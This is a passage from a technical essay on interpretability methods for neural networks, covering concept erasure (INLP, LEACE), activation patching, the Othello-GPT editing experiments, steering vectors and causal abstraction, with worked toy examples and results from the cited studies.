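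Elazar and colleagues saw signs of incomplete erasure in BERT. When they erased the coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, think that BERT probably encodes such properties non-linearly, and that the problem persists with kernel methods, which extend INLP to some non-linear encodings. Alternatively, a later layer may recompute the part of speech from the word and its neighbours. In either case, a small effect on the output would not mean that BERT does not use parts of speech.

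Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* (2023) that no eraser can block every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless it is built with detailed knowledge of how the data were generated. In the worst case, the activations might contain the property in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to break the encryption.

Networks can also compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), knocking out one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B as it recalled facts caused another attention layer to increase its effect. This happened even though Chinchilla was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and had been proposed as the cause of such compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair in several families and sizes of model when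 they removed individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The repair was usually partial, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes overshot the original effect.

They identified two of the mechanisms. One involves the final normalisation step, which rescales the activation. Removing a component can change the scaling factor, so the remaining components have a larger effect. The other involves a few neurons that normally counteract part of the head's effect and do so less when the head is removed.

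These studies removed components, whereas amnesic probing removes a property, so their results apply to it only by analogy. But the same difficulty arises if the network has a backup that becomes active only after damage, because erasing a state could then make little difference even though the state is important in the normal run.

### Removing fewer directions

Much of the trouble with INLP comes from how much it deletes. Mean projection removes only one direction for each value of the property, and it needs no probe. It finds each direction by taking the average activation for that value and subtracting the average for all the others, then projects that direction out.

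Belrose and colleagues proved that, under the usual convex training losses, a linear probe can do no better than ignoring the activations if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the property. The "if" direction holds because convexity makes the probe's loss on the real activations at least as high as it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. When those averages are all equal, the probe cannot tell the classes apart after the replacement, so it can do no better on the real activations.

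Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while moving the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finds the part that correlates with the labels, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*).

Here *μ* is the average activation, *W* rescales the activations, *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling, and *P* projects onto the subspace that correlates with the property. The guarantee has limits even for linear probes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank cases better than chance, as measured by AUROC, after the averages are equal.

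Erasing parts of speech from BERT with LEACE instead of INLP changes which layer appears to rely on them most. Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing with 18 tags. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than guessing, while LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, after subtracting the effect of random removal. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, so a property may matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read.

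In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran the full procedure with all three erasers. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words after erasure, with its accuracy after random removal in brackets. Accuracy without intervention was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP (%) | Mean projection (%) | LEACE (%) |
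|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

In this rerun, INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm. The other methods removed only 41, 45 and 12 directions, and removing that many at random did little harm, so these methods gave the evidence about dependency labels that the original experiment could not. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues restored the labels, accuracy was about 97% for all three properties with both of the other methods, but only 87% for dependency labels with INLP.

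How important a property appears depends heavily on the method used to erase it. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points in the original study. In the rerun, it lowered accuracy by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The results still support the conclusion that BERT's predictions depend on something closely tied to parts of speech, but they don't support the claim that this dependence is large, at least for the last layer when the word is visible.

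Erasing a property from every layer at once has a much larger effect. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing and tried it with parts of speech on LLaMA and Pythia models. For the smallest LLaMA model, scrubbing raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random subspaces left it at 0.69. SAL, an older erasure method, raised it to 3.24, so with SAL alone they would have overestimated the role of parts of speech.

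But LEACE may have led to an overestimate too. In three of the four Pythia models, the error after scrubbing was higher than that of a baseline that uses only word frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than that. The later layers were probably also working badly because they received activations unlike their usual inputs.

### Complete or selective

Erasure changes Network B's output even when it moves the activations as little as possible. Suppose that *n* and *m* agree in 90% of sentences and that singular and plural subjects are equally common. The average of *m* is then 0.8 for plural subjects and −0.8 for singular ones. LEACE must make these averages equal, so it replaces (*n*, *m*) with (0, *m* − 0.8*n*). For a plural question, B now outputs 0.2 instead of 1.

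Any eraser would have to change *m* here, because a probe could guess the subject's number from *m* alone 90% of the time. When two properties are correlated in the data, erasing all information about one must remove some information about the other. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a newer method called SPLINCE protects a chosen label by preserving its covariance with the activations, while still preventing linear probes from recovering the erased property. To use it, the researcher has to know which label needs protection.

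Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how fully interventions change the target property, which they call completeness, and how well they leave other properties alone, which they call selectivity. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different measure.) They used separate "validation" probes, trained on sentences in which the target and non-target properties were independent.

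Their test sentences resembled "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT has to prefer "locks" to "lock". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of the nearer noun, "keys". For erasure, completeness is

1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|,

where *p* is the probability that the validation probe gives to "plural" afterwards. A probe left with a 50–50 guess gives a score of 1, and a fully confident probe gives 0. Selectivity is 1 if the probe for the other noun does not change its prediction at all, and falls towards 0 as the prediction moves.

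These are the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method set to the strength that gave the best balance of the two:

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erase | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | erase | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | replace | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | replace | 0.89 | 0.40 |

RLACE is another linear eraser. AlterRep and FGSM are meant to turn singular into plural or the reverse, AlterRep with linear probes and FGSM with a non-linear one. Making any of the methods stronger eventually made it less selective.

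INLP's completeness of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two answers a probability of about 83% on average. Completeness can be this low even if little of the information remains. For example, if a probe called every erased state "singular" with 90% confidence, completeness would be only 0.2, even though the probe could no longer tell one sentence from another.

Canby and colleagues suggest a related explanation. AlterRep scored far higher than INLP, although both used the same classifiers. When AlterRep changes "boy" to plural, the result should resemble the state for "boys". INLP is meant to remove number altogether, but every subject in an English sentence has number. The validation probe was not trained on erased states, so its output on them may have been unpredictable. BERT's later layers were not trained on erased states either, and they are not retrained after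 the erasure, as a new probe would be. They may therefore still process a state as singular even if a new probe could not recover number from it.

The trade-off has held up better than the ranking of methods. In the preprint, linear replacement was the most reliable in the last three layers, but in the published version (2025), Canby and colleagues report that non-linear interventions are almost always more reliable. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues applied similar measures to newer models, though only to methods that replace a property. On natural sentences, AlterRep scored 0.95 for completeness and 0.65 for selectivity in Llama-3-8B, and 1.00 and 0.32 in the much smaller Pythia-70M.

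Their own method did better on balance in both models. It pushes the activation in the direction that most raises the probability of "are" relative to "is". That may be useful for controlling a model, but it is a poor test of whether the model uses the subject's number. The method chooses the direction for its effect on the verb, so the verb would change whether or not the model relied on the subject's number.

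### Harding's ideal intervention

Harding's criterion of use asks whether the output gets worse after an intervention that reduces the information about one property and changes nothing else. Harding makes this precise by setting two conditions on an "ablate" intervention *a*. The first is that it makes every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the later layers less certain about the property *Z*:

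*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)),

where *H* measures the uncertainty of the probe's prediction. The second is that for every other property *Y*, the predictions of the corresponding probes stay approximately the same.

INLP falls short of this ideal in two ways. First, it considers only linear probes, so the later layers may still be able to decode the property non-linearly. Second, it is designed to maximize uncertainty, although the first condition requires only an increase, and a larger change is more likely to affect other properties. Erasing one property can disturb another when their directions overlap, and some overlap is inevitable if there are more properties than dimensions.

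An experiment can only approximate the ideal. Harding suggests training several probes for the target property and checking the intervention against all of them. Probes for other properties are easy to train, so a researcher can include one for every property that might explain the behaviour. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can separate them, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

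A large drop after targeted erasure, with little effect from random removal, is evidence that later layers depend on something in the erased subspace. Attributing the drop to the property itself also requires evidence that correlated properties didn't cause it. The most direct way to get this evidence is to fit the eraser on data in which the suspected alternatives vary independently of the property, as Canby and colleagues did for their validation probes. In network B, if *n* and *m* were uncorrelated, LEACE would remove only *n* and the output would stay the same. This method protects only against alternatives that the researcher has thought of.

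A null result supports only the claim that the network can do the task without the erased information at that layer. The network may still use a non-linear copy of the information, or the erasure may have activated a backup. A backup in a later layer may hide an effect that was visible earlier. To reduce this risk, Harding suggests checking the effect on each later layer in turn by converting that layer's activations directly into word predictions.

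A null result at one layer also doesn't show that the network makes no use of the property at other layers. Erasing phrase-start information from BERT's last layer did not hurt word prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that BERT had finished using this information by then. When they masked the words and erased the information from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most at layers 5 and 7, though the loss was small.

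## Replacing a state or adding to it: patching and steering

When researchers erase content from a network's state, they can predict only that the output will get worse, which can happen for many reasons. If they give the state new content instead, they can predict much more specifically what the output should become. For example, if they change a model's state for "The keys to the cabinet" to carry "the subject is singular", the model should continue with "is", a word that general damage would not favour.

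Such a result is stronger evidence when a broken network is less likely to produce it by chance. If the only options are "is" and "are", guessing gives the predicted verb half the time. If the prediction is a list of ten moves out of a possible sixty in a board game, a random list of ten would match it about once in 75 billion tries.

### An interchange intervention, step by step

In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the new state comes from another run of the same network. For the number of the subject, a researcher would:

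1. Run the model on a base sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", and check that it prefers "are".
2. Run it on a source sentence, "The key to the cabinet", for which it prefers "is", and save the activation at a chosen layer.
3. Run the base sentence again, but overwrite part of the activation at that layer with the saved values.
4. Let the later layers finish, and see whether the model now prefers "is".

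The researcher should copy only part of the activation. If they copy the whole layer, for every token, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the source run, so any network would produce the source run's output, whatever its states represent.

Copying only part of a state can distinguish Network A, which outputs the subject's number *n*, from Network B, which outputs *m*, the value that marks questions. Let the base be a plural statement, with (*n*, *m*) = (1, −1), and the source a singular question, with (−1, 1). Copying only *n* from the source into the base gives (−1, −1). A's output changes to the source's value, −1, while B's stays the same.

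The part to copy need not be a neuron. To copy the position along a direction *v*, the researcher computes

*h*_new = *h*_base + (*v*·*h*_source − *v*·*h*_base)*v*.

In the earlier two-neuron example, grammatical number lay along *v* = (1/√2, 1/√2). With the plural activation (3, −1) as the base and the singular one (−3, 1) as the source, the formula subtracts (2, 2) from the base and gives (1, −3), the activation for the other singular sentence. Copying only the first neuron's value would have given (−3, −1), which none of the example's four sentences produces. In a real network nobody knows *v* in advance, so researchers may take it from a probe or learn it by gradient descent, as distributed alignment search does.

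A well-chosen source sentence can also rule out other explanations of what a state represents. "The children by the gate" has a plural subject that does not end in *s*. If a state copied from this sentence makes the model continue "The key to the cabinet" with "are", the state does not simply represent "the first noun ends in *s*". But "are" is also the right verb for the source sentence, so this result does not distinguish between "the subject is plural" and "the next verb is plural".

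### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

Patching can break a behaviour or restore it, and the two results support different conclusions. Suppose a network stores whether the subject is singular or plural in two places, *x* and *y*, each 1 for plural and −1 for singular. The later layers might write "are" if either *x* or *y* is 1, or only if both are. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies *x* alone.

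| Rule for writing "are" | Singular *x* copied into a plural run | Plural *x* copied into a singular run |
|---|---|---|
| Either number is 1 | Still "are" | "is" becomes "are" |
| Both numbers are 1 | "are" becomes "is" | Still "is" |

Copying the singular *x* into a plural run tests whether the plural value of *x* is necessary for "are". Copying the plural *x* into a singular run tests whether that value is sufficient. Under the "either" rule, the plural value is sufficient but not necessary, and under the "both" rule, it is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who only tried to break the behaviour would wrongly conclude that a network with the "either" rule does not use *x*. Amnesic probing, which only breaks behaviours, has the same weakness.

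Both conclusions depend on the rest of the run. A plural *x* is "sufficient" for "are" only if the other layers work normally and the sentence calls for a verb. When the network makes a mistake without any intervention, researchers can also try to restore the correct answer by repairing the state that seems wrong.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a network's output follows an edited state uses Othello, a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. The game starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

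Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The moves were written as 60 tokens, one for each square outside the centre, and nothing in the training data described the board or the rules. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

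They then probed the network for the state of each square (black, white or empty). Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 26% for similar probes on an untrained network.

These probes might have been working out the board themselves. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a probe can reconstruct the board even if the network never does, as long as the probe can recover the list of moves from the activations and has learned the rules in its own training. The result for the untrained network is some evidence against this, because an untrained transformer's activations also preserve the moves. But even a board that the network computes might play no part in its predictions, which is why Li and colleagues edited it.

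They started with a list of moves that leads to a board *B* and chose a board *B*′ that differs from it in one square. Then they adjusted the activation *x* for the latest move by gradient descent until the probe decoded *B*′:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*.

Here *p*(*x*) is the probe's prediction, *L* measures how far that prediction is from *B*′, and *α* is the step size. They repeated the edit at each later layer, five layers in all, because later layers also receive information that a single edit does not change. In one example, an edit changed the disc on C4, but the probe at the next layer decoded the original disc again, and the change lasted only after further edits.

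The list of moves still led to *B*, so Li and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions would fit *B* or *B*′. If *B*′ had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Across 1,000 boards reachable by legal play, the edits lowered the average from 2.68 errors per board to 0.12. Each wrong prediction counts twice, once as an illegal move and once as a missing legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about 60 wrong predictions across the 1,000 boards.

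On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is a stricter test because no sequence of moves in the training data could have led to these boards, so the network could only have learned which moves follow by applying something like the rules to individual squares.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time and measured how much each edit changed the probability of the network's top move. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In a network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

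### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether each disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for the best linear probe for black and white.

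Labelling discs "mine" or "yours" gives the same information as labelling them black or white, once one knows whose turn it is. If "mine" is 1 and "yours" is −1, and black to move is 1 and white to move is −1, then the product of the two numbers gives the disc's colour, with 1 for black. Linear probes miss information stored as a product, so a network can encode "mine" along a single direction while no linear probe detects "black".

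This recoding made the edits simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation at each layer. Average errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the gradient method. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

The result for flipped discs is more interesting than the result for erased discs, despite its higher error rate. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes that a world model counts as "learned" only if the simple kind of function that extracts it from the network's activations could not also extract it from the input. Whether a square is empty fails this condition, because a linear function of the move list can compute whether anyone has played there. Whose disc is on the square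 also depends on captures, so the network has to track them.

Nanda and colleagues' recoding also makes clear that the moves following Li and colleagues' first edits could not show whether the network represented "black" or "mine". On any single turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes whose disc it is. The argument for "mine" is that one direction then has the same meaning on every turn, while a direction for "black" would have to reverse with each move.

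### Sufficient but perhaps not necessary

Nanda and colleagues decoded the board and the moves from every layer to test whether the network always works out its moves from the board. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves, but from about move 30 the correct moves often appeared first. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those may be legal moves, so the network may have shortcuts that do not need the full board.

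Editing the represented board still worked late in the game, lowering average errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Changing the represented board is therefore enough to change the predicted moves, even in positions where the network may not need it to predict them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for the task, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later ones refine it using the board.

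In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested sufficiency and necessity on the same circuit. They trained a network on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost enclosed discs. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards. The researchers found a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers that seemed to determine which rules the network applied, and steered it in one direction or the other.

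They measured the result on moves that are legal in only one of the games. Before steering, ordinary Othello's moves received 0.48 of the total probability on these moves. This share rose to 0.68 when they steered towards ordinary Othello and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards the variant. As a control, they steered the attention head that ranked second in their search for the circuit, using a direction learned for that head, and the share did not change.

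Removing the circuit lowered the total probability on legal moves only slightly, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves that are legal only in the wrong game more than a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115. The circuit matters mainly for the few inputs on which the two games differ, so its effect barely shows in an average over all inputs.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

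Later studies support the finding that networks encode the board. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and found that they learned similar features of the board. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023) could decode the board with a linear probe even from a one-layer network. The evidence that networks use this information is less consistent. When Hazineh and colleagues edited the encoded board, they found that networks used it only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

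Chawla and colleagues found that directions learned from one variant of Othello could edit the represented board in another almost as well as that variant's own directions. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) reports that in a network trained on chess, edits to the represented board succeeded 88% of the time with linear probes and 41% of the time with features from sparse autoencoders.

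Networks trained on championship games pose a more serious challenge. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which such a network did not treat the same board as the same state. It would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same position. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

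The editing experiments do not test for this failure, because each test case starts from one list of moves and checks only the next move. A network could pass every case and still treat two sequences of moves that lead to the same board differently. The edits on the network trained on random games are good evidence that its next prediction depends on the state of individual squares, but they do not show that every network from which the board can be decoded has a single, consistent model of the game.

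### Steering, and why it shows less

Steering adds a fixed vector to the activation at a chosen strength:

*h*_new = *h* + *αv*.

A common choice of *v* is the difference between two average activations, as in mean projection. Adding a multiple of *v* can have the same result as patching. In the two-neuron example, adding −2√2 times *v* turns the plural state (3, −1) into the singular state (1, −3), as the interchange intervention did. Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the Othello board by adding a multiple of a vector.

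An interchange intervention copies in a value that the network produced on another input. In steering, the researcher chooses *α* and can raise it until the output changes, even if this pushes *v*·*h* to values it never reaches on ordinary inputs.

A direction can affect the output even if the network never uses it to choose an output. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, *n*, which encodes whether the subject is singular or plural, and *k*, which is 0 for every sentence. The later layers write "are" whenever *n* + 2*k* is positive. Adding −1 to *k* turns every "are" into "is". The network cannot be using *k* to distinguish "The key" from "The keys", because *k* is 0 for both, but a researcher who saw the effect might mistake it for a "singular" direction. Dormant pathways like this one can also distort patching results in subtler ways.

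Another problem is that many different vectors have the same effect. Suppose the later layers depend on the activation only through *u*·*h*, for some direction *u*. Steering then changes this number by *α*(*u*·*v*), so adding a vector at right angles to *u* does not change the output. A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,095 independent directions at right angles to *u*. A steering experiment can show that *v* has some overlap with *u*, but it cannot recover *u*.

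*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves a more general result of this kind for interventions on a single layer. In its experiments on several models and behavioural traits, vectors altered by orthogonal perturbations kept 95–100% of the original steering effect. So even a very effective steering vector may not be the one the network uses.

### Do steering vectors match concepts?

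*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tests whether steering vectors contain the concepts they are named after. The test covered 950 concepts, four methods of making steering vectors and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small open model from Google. Shukla broke each vector into sparse-autoencoder features and looked for the feature that corresponded to the concept. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

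Vectors trained by gradient descent to change the model's behaviour had the largest effects, but they were almost at right angles to the features for their concepts. Vectors from the other methods seemed to match some features, but these mostly concerned formatting and syntax.

This is strong evidence against inferring a vector's content from its effect. It is weaker evidence that the vectors are unrelated to the concepts, because the test relies on the autoencoder having found the features the model uses. The chess experiment gives some reason to doubt that it has, since edits based on autoencoder features succeeded less than half as often as edits based on linear probes.

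A steering vector for one concept can also change judgements about another. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked language models whether syllogisms were valid. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid because the conclusion follows from the premises, even though the conclusion is false. Without written reasoning, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one.

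The researchers made a "plausibility" vector by asking the models whether single statements were true. They subtracted the average activation before the answer "false" from the average before "true". Adding or subtracting this vector at some of the late layers during the syllogism task flipped many judgements of validity. A "validity" vector likewise flipped judgements of plausibility.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that the models conflate validity and plausibility. The vectors for these concepts had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction), while two control concepts had similarities to validity between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, plausibility tended to influence judgements of validity more when the validity and plausibility vectors were more similar.

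They also found that steering with a plausibility vector could change a model's answers even when plausibility ordinarily had almost no effect on them. They measured the influence of plausibility on a scale from 0, where it has no effect, to 1, where it fully determines the judgement. Qwen3-14B scored 0.213 without written reasoning and only 0.014 with it. Yet after the model had reasoned in writing, adding the plausibility vector in some late layers could still flip its judgements of validity.

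### A direction whose effect reverses

The effect of a steering vector can also depend on what came earlier in a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicted whether the model was about to answer "yes" or "no". They fitted it on general questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

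In an empty conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras, as expected. After a scripted conversation in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god, the same steering made it more likely to answer "no" to the same questions.

No such reversal happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, although that conversation also changed many of the model's answers. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86% to 36% after that conversation, while its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after the chakra conversation. A vector tested in one long conversation may therefore work differently in another.

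Lampinen and colleagues studied only a few conversations and did not find the mechanism behind the reversal. But if a direction pushes towards "yes" in one context and "no" in another, either its content changes with the context or the later layers use it differently.

### What controls can add

Someone who defends steering as evidence can accept that a steering vector is not unique. They could claim only that *v* overlaps with something the network uses, not that *v* is exactly the direction it uses. Controls can make this weaker claim quite convincing.

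One control is to add random vectors of the same length as *v*. Half of all directions push the output the right way, but most do so very weakly. In a layer with *d* neurons, the typical overlap between *u* and a random direction is about 1/√*d*, which is 1/64 when *d* is 4,096. If *v* reliably turns "are" into "is" and a hundred random vectors do not, the change is not just the effect of adding any vector of that length.

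Random vectors are a weak comparison, however. As with erasure, a vector for a correlated property could outperform them too. A better comparison uses vectors made in the same way for rival properties or for other parts of the network, as Chawla and colleagues did with their second-ranked attention head. For the syllogisms, one could add the vectors for the two control concepts and count how many judgements of validity they flip.

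A researcher should also check for side effects. If *v* carries only the subject's number, adding it should change "are" to "is" without changing the verb's tense or what the sentence is about. The scoring of the Othello edits includes such a check, because an edit that disturbed other squares would usually produce wrong moves elsewhere on the board. Chawla and colleagues made a similar check when they steered their network towards the variant's rules at the fifth layer. Moves that fit those rules became more likely, while the board that a probe could decode from later layers hardly changed.

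*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* lists assumptions under which researchers could recover a vector uniquely. These assumptions include sparsity, statistical independence, and agreement across layers and environments. Testing in several environments would also help catch reversals like the one in the chakra conversation, but only if the tests included a context where the reversal occurs.

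None of these controls would detect a direction like *k*, which might outperform every random vector and have no side effects. To rule this out, the researcher has to check that the position along *v* varies with the subject's number in runs without steering, and then remove that variation. Setting *k* to its average changes nothing, because it is already 0 for every sentence, whereas setting *n* to its average removes the information that later layers need to distinguish "The key" from "The keys".

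## Matching a network to a simple causal model

An interchange intervention tests whether one part of a network's state affects the output as its supposed content predicts. Explanations of a network's behaviour usually claim more. Someone might say that a network works out whether two shapes match, separately works out whether two faces match, and then compares the results. This explanation predicts the output for any input when we change either of those two results, or both. In causal abstraction, researchers turn such an explanation into a simple causal model, run it alongside the network, make matching changes to both, and check whether the outputs still agree.

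### The "same or different" task as a causal model

The shapes and faces come from a psychological test called the hierarchical equality task. The subject has to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. The correct answer is "yes" for two matching shapes beside two matching faces, or two mismatched shapes beside two mismatched faces, and "no" for a matching pair beside a mismatched pair. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, and some psychologists have argued that it requires a kind of symbolic thought that neural networks lack.

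Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the obvious solution as a causal model. A causal model has a set of variables, a list of values that each can take, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes its value from other variables. Here the inputs *A*₁ to *A*₄ are each 0 or 1, and the mechanisms are:

*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

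*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0

*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ record whether each pair matches, and *C* is the answer, with 1 for "yes".

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set *B*₂ to 1, it no longer depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄, and *C* is 1 whenever the first pair matches. Pearl writes this as do(*B*₂ = 1). An interchange intervention is a hard intervention whose constant is the variable's value in a run on another input.

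A neural network is a causal model too. Its neurons are the variables, and its weights and fixed functions define the mechanisms. We can therefore intervene on the network and on the simple model in the same sense.

### Exact transformation

Let *L* be the network (the "low-level" model) and *H* the simple, "high-level" one. To compare them we need two maps. The map τ takes a complete list of the network's values to a complete list of values for the variables of *H*. The map ω takes an intervention on the network to the matching intervention on *H*. Then *H* is an exact transformation of *L* if, for every intervention *i* in some chosen set,

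τ(Run(*L*_i)) = Run(*H*_ω(i)),

where Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished, and *L*_i is the network after the intervention *i*. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, apply it to the simple model and let that run. The two routes must always end in the same place. The maps must also cover every setting of the simple model and every intervention on it, so that no part of the hypothesis goes untested.

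The strength of this test depends heavily on the choice of interventions. If *i* sets only the network's inputs, the equation requires the network to give the right answers and τ to recover *B*₁ and *B*₂ from the network's values, which a perfect probe could also do. A network that computed *B*₁ but never used it could pass. If *i* also changes the states that stand for *B*₁ and *B*₂, the equation also requires the later layers to respond to those states as *C* responds to its two inputs.

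### Grouping neurons

The simplest way to get the two maps is to assign each variable of the simple model its own non-overlapping group of neurons, ignore any neurons left over, and specify which values of each group correspond to each value of its variable. If the result is an exact transformation, *H* is a constructive abstraction of *L*.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small hand-built network. It uses the function ReLU(*x*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer compares the members of each pair:

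*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃).

The second hidden layer combines these numbers:

*g*₁ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *g*₂ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂)

*g*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂), *g*₄ = ReLU(*h*₃ + *h*₄).

The output is

*y* = ReLU(*g*₁ + *g*₂ − 0.99*g*₃ − 0.99*g*₄),

and the answer is "yes" if *y* is 0 and "no" if it is positive.

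To match the network to the circuit, let *B*₁ correspond to the pair (*h*₁, *h*₂), with *B*₁ = 1 when the two numbers are equal. Let *B*₂ correspond to (*h*₃, *h*₄) in the same way, and *C* to *y*. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. A matching first pair gives (*h*₁, *h*₂) = (0, 0), and a mismatched one gives (1, 0) or (0, 1).

The table shows one interchange intervention in both models. It copies *B*₁ from the source into the base, which for the network means copying *h*₁ and *h*₂.

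| | Base run | Source run | Base with *B*₁ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| *B*₁, *B*₂ | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Simple model's answer | no | no | yes |
| *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| *y* | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer | no | no | yes |

Both ordinary runs end in "no", but the intervention produces "yes", as the circuit predicts. Copying the source's answer into the base would have produced "no".

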